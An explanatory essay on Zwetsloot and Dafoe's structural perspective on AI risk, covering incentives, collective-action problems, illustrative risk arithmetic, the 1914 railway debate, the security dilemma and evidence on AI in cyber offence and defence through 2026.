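# How technology creates risk by changing incentives: Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective on AI

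## Misuse, accidents and the case for a third perspective

The structural perspective on risks from artificial intelligence (AI) is a way of explaining how technology can lead to harm by changing the incentives of people, firms and states, and how competition among them affects the technology they build. The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced it in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, which appeared on 11 February 2019 in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. Writers on AI at the time mostly sorted its dangers into misuse, where someone uses a system to do wrong, and accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that these two categories miss harms that can occur when nobody abuses the technology and it works as designed.

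Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student at Yale and a research fellow at Georgetown University. Dafoe was an associate professor at Oxford, where he directed the Center for the Governance of AI, with which Zwetsloot was also affiliated. Before turning to AI, Dafoe studied war. At Yale he worked on the causes of the liberal peace (the tendency of liberal states not to fight one another) and on reputation and honour as motives for war, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Allan Dafoe*. This training shows in the essay, which takes its vocabulary from social science and its hardest examples from international security. Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies competing to build the most capable systems. Zwetsloot's later work at Georgetown dealt with the AI workforce, immigration and technology transfer between the United States and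 China, according to CSET's staff profile *Remco Zwetsloot*.

### AI policy in early 2019

Governments had only just begun to plan for AI. Dutton (2018) counted 18 national and regional strategies by November 2018 in *Building an AI World*, a survey for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. Canada's was the first, in March 2017. Nine strategies came with funding, and the other nine were guiding documents. Dutton scored each one on eight policy areas, including ethical standards, and found that 15 of the 18 put the most emphasis on scientific research or industrial use. The United States and Russia had no coordinated strategy, although both funded a good deal of AI research through their militaries.

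The American position changed on the day the essay appeared, when President Donald Trump signed *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an executive order that launched the American AI Initiative. He told agencies to treat AI research as a budget priority, to lower barriers to testing and using AI, and to protect American AI technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". The order also addresses civil liberties, privacy and public trust, but its main aim is to keep the United States ahead in AI.

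Zwetsloot and Dafoe opened their essay with three other initiatives. One was the International Panel on AI, which Canada and France were setting up on the model of the UN's climate panel. (Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the two countries had launched it in the preceding couple of months, but the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) describes the December 2018 announcement, which gave the panel a mandate, as a first step.) The Prime Minister of Canada published the mandate, which listed eight sample themes, including privacy, trust, the future of work and human rights. Geopolitical developments were one of six viewpoints the panel was to consider, but no sample theme dealt with rivalry between countries.

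The US Congress had created a National Security Commission on AI in the defence authorisation act of 2018, as the law blog Inside Global Tech reported in *AI Update NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI* (2018). The names of its 15 members became public on 18 January 2019. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, led the commission, with Robert Work, a former senior Pentagon official, as co-chair. According to C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019), the members were to study how the United States could keep a technological advantage, and to consider the ethics of military AI and the risks of its use by any country.

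The remaining initiative came from the Pentagon, which had asked an advisory group, the Defense Innovation Board, for ethical principles on the use of AI in war. Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019) traced the request partly to Project Maven, a programme that applied AI to military drone footage. Google employees had revolted against their company's part in it, Google had said it would not renew the contract, and defence officials hoped that published principles would reassure other firms. In its *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, the board eventually recommended that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In the same passage, it calls a competitive advantage in AI essential to national security, but it does not say there what the Pentagon should do if pursuing that advantage conflicts with the principles.

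### Misuse and accidents

Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave two examples. Better generation of speech, text and images had made it possible to create deepfakes, which are realistic but synthetic photographs, video or audio. People could use them to disrupt politics or trick victims into giving up passwords. Better drones, together with software that steers them and recognises targets, had raised fears of a bomb that finds its own way to a victim. Specialists call such technologies "dual use" because they also have ordinary, harmless uses. Remedies therefore tend to focus on access. For instance, researchers might submit work for review before publication, to keep dangerous methods from people who would abuse them. Dafoe had contributed to this research as a co-author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial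 Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a long report with 26 authors.

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend. The essay's example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), the usual reference in the technical literature, describes a designer who has an objective in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, and a system that produces harmful and unexpected results when used for that objective. An accident in this sense does not require bad luck or a broken part. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a system can carry out its assigned task effectively and still produce consequences its designers wanted to avoid, because they left something important out when they specified the task.

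Engineers who try to prevent AI accidents work to make systems interpretable, so that people can partly understand how a system reaches its outputs, and robust, so that it does not fail catastrophically when conditions change. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) described machine learning as powerful but fragile, and expected its unpredictable failures to do more harm as it enters hospitals, power plants and weapons.

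Many harms fall between deliberate wrongdoing and unforeseeable failure, so calling something an accident does not settle whether anyone is to blame. A manager who releases a product knowing that it might hurt someone does not intend the injury, but can hardly call it unforeseeable. In a discussion of Whittlestone and a co-author's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, one reader proposed a scale drawn from law: intent, a known side effect, recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and true accident. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

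Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that analysts of misuse and accidents tend to look only at the "last step in a causal chain", meaning the person who abused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. Policy then focuses on the same step. Governments and companies write ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technologies, and punish culprits to deter others. Earlier events in the chain get less attention, though some of them may be easier to change.

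The way specialists divided up the field offers some evidence for this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes Amodei and colleagues' scheme, which sorts problems by where in the technical design process things went wrong. A sales deadline or a rival's product launch has no obvious place in that scheme.

AI ethics guidelines offer weaker evidence for the same point. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents with ethical principles for AI, 88% of them from after 2016. In 24 of them, the issuer addressed its own circle, such as a company's employees or an association's members. That fits the complaint about single actors, but counting addressees doesn't measure how much thought the writers gave to competition. Jobin and colleagues also mention that critics suspect companies of publishing principles to avoid regulation. If the critics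 are right, the guidelines are partly a product of incentives.

Whittlestone and her co-author use climate change as their example of what an analyst can miss by looking only for misuse or malfunction. A petrol engine works as designed and its owner uses it to drive to work, yet the emissions of very many such engines warm the planet.

### Structure, incentives and collective action

Social scientists use "structure" for the environment and incentives in which actors decide, and "agency" for an actor's own motives, competence and choices. Suppose a driver speeds past a school. Someone who explains this by agency will point to the driver's impatience and may suggest a fine. Someone who explains it by structure will point out that the road is wide and straight, that most drivers speed on it, and that narrowing it would slow them all. These explanations can both be true. Zwetsloot and Dafoe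 leaned towards structural explanations because they thought that in many situations a change in one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk.

An incentive is anything that raises or lowers what an actor can expect to gain from a choice. A company that pays its couriers by the parcel gives them a reason to hurry. Paying them by the hour removes that reason without changing their characters. Whittlestone and her co-author define structural causes as incentives that make actors more likely to do things that result in harm, even if they are competent and mean well.

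Some of the most important incentives arise because the person who decides does not bear all the consequences. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone else an externality. A household with a wood stove enjoys the heat while the neighbours breathe the smoke. A flu vaccination has a beneficial externality, since it also protects the recipient's colleagues. Suppose an action brings the actor a benefit *B* but costs the actor *c* and other people *e*. A self-interested actor goes ahead whenever *B* is greater than *c*, but the group as a whole gains only if *B* is greater than *c* + *e*. When *B* is between *c* and *c* + *e*, the actor has good reason to do something that makes the group worse off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not use the word "externality" in their essay, but they had the same idea in mind when they asked whether a technology opens up new trade-offs between private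 gain and public harm.

In a collective-action problem, each actor's best choice leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. The crowd at a football match is a familiar case. If everyone sits, watching is worth 2 to each spectator. A spectator who stands while the others sit sees better and gets 3, but one who sits while the others stand sees nothing and gets 0. If everyone stands, the view is no better than if everyone sat, their legs ache, and each gets 1. Each spectator gets one point more by standing, whatever the others do, so everybody stands and gets 1 instead of 2. Asking one considerate spectator to sit down does not help much, because that person can no longer see the match and the rest of the crowd stays standing. A rule for the whole stand, or some other way for the spectators to sit down together, would help.

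These spectators are neither malicious nor incompetent, and each fully understands the situation. This is why political scientists find the model useful for thinking about states and firms. The model cannot show whether a particular contest over AI has these payoffs.

### Two questions about AI

From this vocabulary Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew two questions for anyone assessing a risk from AI:

- How can AI systems affect structures and incentives?
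- How do structures and incentives affect the decisions that people make about AI systems?

To assess AI's effects on structure, an analyst looks for ways AI could pressure decision-makers, including capable and well-meaning ones, to make costly or risky choices. The essay's leading example is nuclear deterrence, which AI might unsettle by making it easier to find and destroy an opponent's weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also listed several economic possibilities. If AI brings increasing returns to scale, so that a firm becomes more productive as it grows, large companies will outcompete small ones and markets will move towards monopoly. If AI makes machines a cheaper substitute for workers, employers have more reason to replace them. If AI makes it easier to collect data and profit from it, privacy is likely to shrink. The authors put no probabilities on these outcomes and said the plausibility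 of the nuclear scenario "remains to be seen".

The opposite question is how structure affects AI, and it applies to many events that at first look like ordinary accidents or misuse. Engineers who fear for their jobs, or whose firm is losing to a competitor, may accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. In an earlier set of slides, Dafoe had quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who warned in January 2017 of a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety. Incentives can also contribute to misuse. Whittlestone and her co-author give the example of researchers who publish a model to earn a reputation, after which other people use it to spread misinformation.

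The two effects can reinforce each other. A new capability may sharpen competition, which may lead developers to release the next one with less testing. Dafoe was still working with this idea six years later. The notes to his 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, summarise his view that technology opens doors and that military and economic competition pushes people through them.

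Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered the structural perspective as a complement to the study of misuse and accidents, which they credited with prompting useful work. Deepfakes show how the approaches can address the same harm. Someone concerned with misuse will want to know who made a fake video and how to keep such people from the tools. A structural analyst will notice that the tools have made fakes cheap to produce, so more people find it worthwhile, and that catching one forger does not change this incentive. Dafoe's own slides from that year, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, carry the heading "Structural Risks from Artificial Intelligence". Some later writers have also treated structure as a separate category of risk, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly describe it in the essay as a perspective.

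Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted to add historians and social scientists to the experts already involved in work on AI risk. People concerned with misuse were consulting experts on other dual-use fields such as biotechnology, people concerned with accidents were turning to machine learning engineers, and many initiatives had brought in ethicists. Historians and social scientists had been slow to take an interest in AI, with some exceptions, mostly in economics, although many of them spend their careers studying how wars, segregation and climate change can come about without anyone wanting them.

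## The argument that changing one actor leaves the risk in place

Zwetsloot and Dafoe prefer structural explanations because they expect that the risk would often have stayed about the same even if the person who abused a technology had meant well, or the engineer who built it had been more careful. Google DeepMind later used a similar counterfactual test in its definition of structural risk.

Written out in steps, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

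1. The chain of causes that leads to a harm is often long.
2. A technology that works as intended can change people's incentives early in that chain.
3. Under some incentives, changing one actor's behaviour barely changes the risk.
4. Policy should therefore often act on the incentives.

One good example is enough to show that a working technology *can* change incentives in a harmful way. To show that policy should *often* address incentives, someone would have to survey many harms and compare the remedies, which the essay does not do.

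### Long chains and working technology

Most harms have long histories. In *New Light on 1914?*, a forum on the origins of the First World War, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) quote the historian Paul Schroeder, who complained that good historians correctly say Prussia started the war of 1806 against Napoleon but do not ask why. Frederick William III was a timid king who wanted only peace and neutrality, and Schroeder thought historians should ask what could have driven him to gamble everything on a war.

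But a policymaker cannot decide where to intervene just from knowing that the chain is long. An analyst still has to find out how strong each link is. In 2020 Dafoe pointed out that policies to reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy, though they act much earlier in the chain. These policies work because smoking is a strong cause of cancer. When the links are weaker, an early measure is less likely to succeed. If it has to work through four further steps, each with a 70% chance of going as hoped, it succeeds only about 24% of the time.

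Dafoe's main example that year was the combustion engine, which he connected to urban sprawl, climate change, blitzkrieg warfare and strategic bombers. He thought it hard to blame any of these on the negligence or malice of one person or group, or to find a single agent whose behaviour we could have changed to prevent them. Such effects are diffuse, uncertain and slow to appear, so the people affected can hardly bargain over them in advance.

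Urban sprawl fits this description well. Cars made it easier to live far from work, so households moved out and shops followed, until even people who would rather have walked needed a car. The military examples fit less well, because generals planned the offensives and air forces sent bombers to destroy things. Still, a country that gave up its own bombers would have remained exposed to everyone else's. In all four cases the engine did what its makers intended, which is enough to establish that technology can create risk even when it works as intended, regardless of how one judges harder cases such as AI's possible effect on nuclear second-strike forces.

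### The avalanche in numbers

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risks to an avalanche. They write that it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set the snow moving. Whittlestone and her co-author explain that this is because many people might set off the avalanche, so preventing it would mean stopping every one of them. They consider this essentially the same idea as the AI researcher Andrew Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process", which is roughly a process that leads to the same result whichever agents take part.

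Some invented numbers show how this works. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the first actor triggers the disaster, *p*₂ the chance that the second does, and so on up to *pₙ*. If the actors are independent and any one of them is enough to cause the disaster, everyone escapes only when nobody triggers it. The total risk is therefore

*R* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

Suppose 20 skiers cross the slope and each has a 10% chance of starting an avalanche. The risk of an avalanche is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 87.8%. Persuading one skier to stay home reduces it to 86.5%. Making the slope less steep, so that each skier's chance is halved, reduces it to 64.2%.

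The result is very different if one skier is far more dangerous than the rest. If that skier has an 80% chance of starting an avalanche and the other nineteen have a 0.5% chance each, the total risk is 81.8%, close to the previous total. Keeping the dangerous skier at home would cut it to 9.1%, while halving everyone's chance would leave it at 42.8%.

| Actors and their chances | Risk at the start | Most dangerous actor removed (or any one, if equal) | Everyone's chance halved |
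|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at 10% each | 87.8% | 86.5% | 64.2% |
| 1 at 80%, 19 at 0.5% each | 81.8% | 9.1% | 42.8% |
| 3 at 10% each | 27.1% | 19.0% | 14.3% |

Removing an actor prevents the disaster only if that actor would have triggered it and nobody else would have. With 20 equal skiers, the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1.4%, because someone else usually starts the avalanche anyway. For the dangerous skier, it is 0.8 × 0.995¹⁹, or 72.7%. The premise that changing one actor barely matters therefore holds when there are many actors who are about equally dangerous, but not when one of them accounts for most of the danger.

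The argument also fails when a disaster requires several actors at once. Suppose three officers must each turn a key to launch a missile, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. The risk of a launch is 72.9%, but it falls to zero if any one officer refuses. Anyone using the avalanche image therefore needs to know whether one actor can cause the harm alone or several must act together.

Even in the case that best suits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument, their policy conclusion needs a further premise, that someone can change the incentives at a reasonable cost. If 20 skiers pose equal risks, halving each one's risk lowers the total risk by about 17 times as much as removing one skier. But if it also costs 50 times as much, a government with a small budget might do better to start with individual skiers.

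### When few firms can build the most capable AI

Very few companies have the money, chips and staff to build the most capable AI systems. Their situation is closer to the last row of the table than to the slope with 20 skiers. When one of three equal firms drops out, the risk falls by nearly a third, from 27.1% to 19.0%. The premise is therefore weaker for the leading AI developers than for climate change, where the actors include a vast number of drivers. If one developer is much more reckless than the others, a regulator has good reason to focus on that company.

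But the calculation assumes that the other two firms carry on as before. If one firm withdraws, its customers, investors and researchers may move to its rivals, who might then build more systems or build them faster. If the chance of disaster at each remaining firm rose from 10% to about 14.6%, the total risk would be back at 27.1%. The withdrawal could also lower the risk at each remaining firm, since firms with one fewer competitor may feel able to take more time, and the formula cannot predict which effect will occur.

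The effect of a firm's withdrawal may also fade over time. Techniques spread and computing gets cheaper, so a capability that three firms have now may be available to 20 in a few years. Stopping one of the three would then mostly delay the risk. A small number of firms also makes structural measures easier, because three companies can agree on a common rule more easily than 20 can.

Whether the premise is true also depends on who counts as an actor. One company out of three may make a large difference to the total risk, but one engineer among the thousands it employs makes almost none, since a manager can give the work to someone else.

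### The railways of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. The continental powers depended on reservists, whom they had to call up and carry to the frontier by train. One German army corps needed 6,010 railcars in 280 trains, according to the popular history site HistoryNet. Because the schedules interlocked, governments had to decide quickly and could hardly mobilise only part of their forces. Russian leaders, for instance, did not at first realise that mobilising against Austria alone would interfere with a later general mobilisation.

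Germany's Schlieffen Plan made the pressure worse. It relied on Germany's ability to mobilise faster than Russia and defeat France before the Russian army was ready. Each day that Russia prepared without a German response reduced Germany's head start. On this account, leaders who only wanted to defend themselves had reason to mobilise early, and doing so gave their neighbours the same reason. In *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, Derrick quotes the best-known statement of this view, the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables".

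Historians have challenged nearly every part of this account. Marc Trachtenberg, whose essay is the focus of the forum by Jervis and colleagues, doubts that military schedules overrode political decisions. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, abruptly changed course when he learned that Russia had begun to mobilise against Austria. At three in the morning on 30 July, he demanded that the Austrians accept a negotiated settlement. Russia's military measures had given him a reason to negotiate, although they also gave Germany a reason to fight before its position got worse. Trachtenberg concludes that the Russians moved too quickly, that the British, who were trying to mediate, moved too slowly, and that events could easily have gone differently.

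The timetables were partly a matter of choice. *Railroads During Mobilization*, an account of the German deployment, links the army's inflexibility to the General Staff's 1913 decision to plan only for the western theatre.

Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, also explains the war by its leaders' situation, but he gives the railways a different role. He argues that railways, machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened defenders. European soldiers and politicians believed these technologies favoured attackers, and so thought even a short delay could be fatal. Russia's agriculture minister warned of "certain catastrophe" if the country put off mobilising. By Van Evera's estimate, a state could gain at most about two to four days by mobilising first, because its adversaries detected most secret preparations within 18 hours and responded within another day or two.

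Van Evera breaks the incentive to move first into three parts: how secretly a state can act, how far moving first shifts the balance of forces, and how much territory that shift allows the state to take or hold. The incentive disappears if secrecy is impossible or if the shift has no effect on who can conquer what. In 1914 leaders misjudged both secrecy and the prospects for conquest. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently believed that his country could mobilise unnoticed, until the German ambassador arrived at the ministry carrying one of the red posters that announced the mobilisation. Van Evera claims only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive", meaning that states acted partly to move before their rivals did. But he thinks that if leaders had understood the strength of the defence, the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed minor.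 If he is right, better information could have reduced the danger without any change to the railways.

Other scholars put more weight on what particular leaders wanted. In the same forum, Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia, because it wanted to fight before Russia became too strong. He considers the order in which the armies mobilised a distraction. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish this view, that Germany preferred even a world war to the status quo, from a milder one, that it wanted a continental war and got a world war by mistake. In *War Planning 1914*, Hamilton and Herwig attribute the war to decisions that small groups of leaders made based on how they judged the threats to their countries.

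Each account fits a different version of the arithmetic. If Copeland is right, Germany resembles the one skier with an 80% chance, and a different German policy would have removed most of the danger. On Trachtenberg's account, war required several governments to act as they did, which is more like the officers with their keys. Van Evera's account is closest to the avalanche, because he describes a pressure on every government that would have remained if one statesman had been wiser. He adds that his explanation does not depend on how aggressive Germany's aims were, although those aims affect how the belief in attack led to war.

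The structural argument does not depend on the railways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use them as an illustration and acknowledge that scholars still debate their importance, and climate change is a much less disputed case of harm from technology that works. But the railways in 1914 are their only historical example of defensive states drawn into a great war by a technology that nobody was misusing. Losing that example would matter most for their warnings about AI and nuclear crises, which describe a similar sequence of events.

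### Individuals who change structures

One objection is that individuals change the course of events, and sometimes the structure itself. General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilisation section in 1914, provides evidence for both sides. He later wrote that the war was settled once his government made its decisions on 24 July, and that the remaining telegrams were for show. But Trachtenberg notes that in the same article he said war could have been avoided if other men had been in charge of the Russian military.

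Dafoe himself emphasised the role of individuals when he wrote in 2020 about the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control after the Second World War. He thought the most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people such as Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly wrecked it, and Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal, distorted it and argued for it badly.

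The objection is correct, but a person can make a difference either by changing their own behaviour or by changing the choices that other people face. A skier who stays at home removes one of 20 chances of an avalanche, while one who persuades the resort to close the slope protects everyone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe can only mean the first kind of change when they write that a change in one agent's behaviour would leave the risk much as it was. A general who rewrites a war plan or a diplomat who drafts a workable treaty makes the second kind. On the structural argument, such people matter more, because their work can reduce a risk that one participant's good conduct would leave mostly in place.

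Few people can change a structure, and those who can have usually gained that power by doing well under it. For example, a chief executive whose company leads the market may have the most influence over a shared safety rule and also the most to lose from it.

### Preventing a harm and being responsible for it

That no single actor could have prevented a harm is a claim about cause and effect, and it does not follow that no one is morally responsible. Suppose six soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner they know to be innocent. The prisoner would still have died if one of them had refused, yet each is responsible for taking part. The same is true of a skier who knows a slope is dangerous and crosses it because others will cross it anyway.

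Dafoe nearly treated the two claims as one in his remarks on the combustion engine, where he moved from the difficulty of blaming anyone directly to the difficulty of finding anyone who could have averted the harm. An ordinary driver may be both hard to blame for climate change and unable to avert it. But an oil company that knows what its product does to the climate may deserve blame for its part in the warming even if it could not stop it alone. Whittlestone's co-author made a related point when discussing their post with a reader, saying that when something goes wrong, the cause is often a mixture of bad intentions, incompetence and incentives.

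People in charge have an interest in confusing the two claims. Trachtenberg remarks that the story of leaders dragged into war by military schedules was always attractive partly because it excused the politicians of every country. An AI company could likewise say that its rivals would have released a dangerous system if it had not released one first. This might be true, and it would affect which policy would work, but the company would still have chosen to release the system.

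An actor may also be responsible for having helped create the situation that constrains it. When Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum, taught collective-action problems, a student would occasionally ask, "Who put the people in this situation?", which he thought was a good question. Germany's conduct in July 1914 may have been reasonable for a country surrounded by enemies, he wrote, but its earlier behaviour had helped to surround it. Similarly, a company that cannot safely slow down alone may still be to blame if it spent the previous years lobbying against a rule that would have slowed everyone.

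## Five ways a technology can change incentives

If a working technology can give people reasons to do harm, analysts need some way to find such technologies before the harm occurs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest five questions:

- Does the technology make defensive actions overlap with offensive ones, so that it is harder to tell who is aggressive?
- Does it produce dual-use capabilities that could spread easily?
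- Does it leave people less sure about one another, or more likely to misread one another?
- Does it let some people profit at the public's expense, or let a system perform better if its makers accept less safety?
- Does it make competition look more like a winner-take-all contest?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask all five questions in one paragraph and do not explain how each mechanism works. A technology changes an incentive when it alters what someone can gain, do or know, so that they have reason to choose differently. Cars did this when they drew households out of the cities. Car noise is an unwelcome side effect rather than a change in incentives, because it bothers the neighbours but gives nobody a reason to drive more.

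### Offence and defence become hard to tell apart

In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He argued that a railway would give Britain a defensive advantage if only Britain built one, and Russia an offensive advantage if only Russia did. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis (1978) quotes the memorandum in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* and points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

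This is a security dilemma, a situation in which what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe. Jervis argues that its severity depends on two things. One is whether states can distinguish offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. The other is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. Together they give four possible worlds:

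| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States cannot tell offence from defence | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states can often all be fairly safe |
| States can tell offence from defence | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and states get some warning | Doubly stable |

A hypothetical example shows why both matter. Suppose two states buy weapons that work equally well for attack and defence, and each must spend *r* dollars to offset every dollar the other spends. One state spends an extra $100 million. If *r* is 0.5, the other replies with $50 million, the first with $25 million, and so on, and the total never exceeds $200 million. If *r* is 1.2, each reply is larger than the last, and the arms race continues until something else stops it. But if the second state can reply with something useless for attack, such as a fixed fortification,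 the first has no reason to respond.

Access to a computer network is especially hard to classify as offensive or defensive. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan (2017) argues that even two states that mean each other no harm will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems. A targeted cyberattack takes long preparation inside the target's network, so a state that wants the option in wartime has to break in during peacetime. States also break in to defend themselves. Buchanan describes how the US National Security Agency got into the computers that Chinese operators were using for their own intrusions and learned about their tools, past victims and future targets. A state that discovers an intruder cannot easily tell whether the purpose is attack or defense, and even an intruder who came only to look around has enough access to start erasing data. Breaking in therefore gives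 the other side a reason to do the same, but a state that stays out gives up both warning of attacks and wartime options.

*The cybersecurity dilemma in a nutshell*, a summary of Buchanan's book, lists several objections to his argument: victims may be unable to identify the intruder, cyberattacks do not threaten a state's survival, and capabilities are so unequal that one more intrusion hardly adds to a weak state's fears. Buchanan replies that well-resourced states often can identify intruders, that a threat can provoke a response without being existential, and that the problem remains between states of similar strength.

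Zwetsloot and Dafoe report a common worry that AI will strengthen cyber offence more than defence, which would increase the pressure to break in early and to escalate in a crisis. But AI could also reduce that pressure. If a model can find a way into a network in hours instead of weeks, a state has less need to break in years in advance. It is unclear which effect is larger.

The evidence from 2025 on whether AI favours attackers or defenders was mixed. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the future balance unclear. In a US government competition, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents against each other in contests where each side attacks and defends. Once defenders had to keep their services running as well as keep intruders out, the success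 rates of attack and defence no longer differed significantly. The study treats this as near-parity, though having too few matches could also explain the lack of a significant difference.

Better data came after April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, under its Project Glasswing programme. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these firms with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

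The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell by more than half because disclosures more than doubled while the number of exploited flaws did not change. Attackers may have done exactly what they did before. Still, the firms published far more information about weaknesses in their software without any visible increase in exploitation. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches.

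Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been more worried about attackers. In September 2026 one of its technology chiefs, Dave Chismon, argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster and more cheaply. In December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Such a test measures what attackers can do,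 not how much the same models help defenders.

These findings are compatible, because AI may affect organisations differently. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the balance depends on whose costs fall faster, and that well-resourced defenders may gain while others fall further behind. Large software makers can search their own code for flaws with the best models, but a hospital with old computers and a small budget may just face more attacks. However, the essay's argument is about states, and hardly any of this evidence deals with states in a crisis.

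Glasswing also offers a partial way around the dilemma. A firm that looks for flaws in its own code does not enter anyone else's network, and its patches protect foreign users of the same software. In Jervis's terms, others can recognise this as a defensive action. The model itself can still be used for defence or attack, because the flaws it finds can be exploited as well as repaired.

### Dangerous capabilities spread

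Developers of closed models keep the trained parameters, or weights, on their own servers and let customers use the models over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers who use capable open-weight models can work offline, where no provider can watch them or suspend their accounts.

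When such models spread, attacks become easier. A criminal who already wanted to break into companies gains a new option more than a new motive, so the result is ordinary misuse. The effect on developers is more clearly structural, because a developer can achieve less by holding back when someone else is likely to publish something similar soon.

Suppose withholding a dangerous model would lose a company $60 million in sales but prevent $10 million of harm each month until someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. If open models lag by 12 months, withholding the model prevents $120 million of harm. If they lag by four months, it prevents only $40 million, and even a company that cared about strangers' losses as much as its own would have reason to release the model.

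The calculation leaves out what defenders can do with the extra time. Restricted access under Glasswing let software makers find and fix flaws before comparable models were available to others, so a short delay can have lasting value. But this works only if users install the fixes. The British technology trade association techUK notes in *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), its summary of the NCSC's annual review, that even state-linked intruders often got in through flaws victims had left unpatched.

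The lag is hard to measure. Mosk reports that the Chinese models available during his study, including DeepSeek and Qwen, whose developers publish many of their weights, were behind Mythos at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks. The value of a given lag also depends on how fast the best models improve. A year before Mythos, no model could solve any of the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking exercises. Mythos solved 73% of them, so a one-year lag would have made a large difference on this test.

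An attacker may not need the best model, though. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks in autumn 2026 largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. It added that these tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. Open models apparently became useful to criminals before catching up with the frontier, and criminals who buy from illegal resellers do not have to wait for open models to improve. For a developer deciding whether to withhold a model, the relevant lag is the time until open models can do the particular harm.

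### Uncertainty about what a rival can do

Although states can count missile silos from satellites, they cannot easily tell what a rival's AI systems can do, because a laboratory can keep a model secret and two models of very different ability can run on the same chips.

Suppose a government thinks the probability is *q* that its rival has secretly gained a decisive capability. If the rival has it and the government is unprepared, the government loses *L*. If the government prepares, it loses *K* either way, but we assume for simplicity that preparing removes the danger. The government should prepare whenever *qL* is greater than *K*. With *L* = 100 and *K* = 5, it prepares if it thinks the probability is above 5%. Its preparations may then alarm the rival, which goes through the same calculation.

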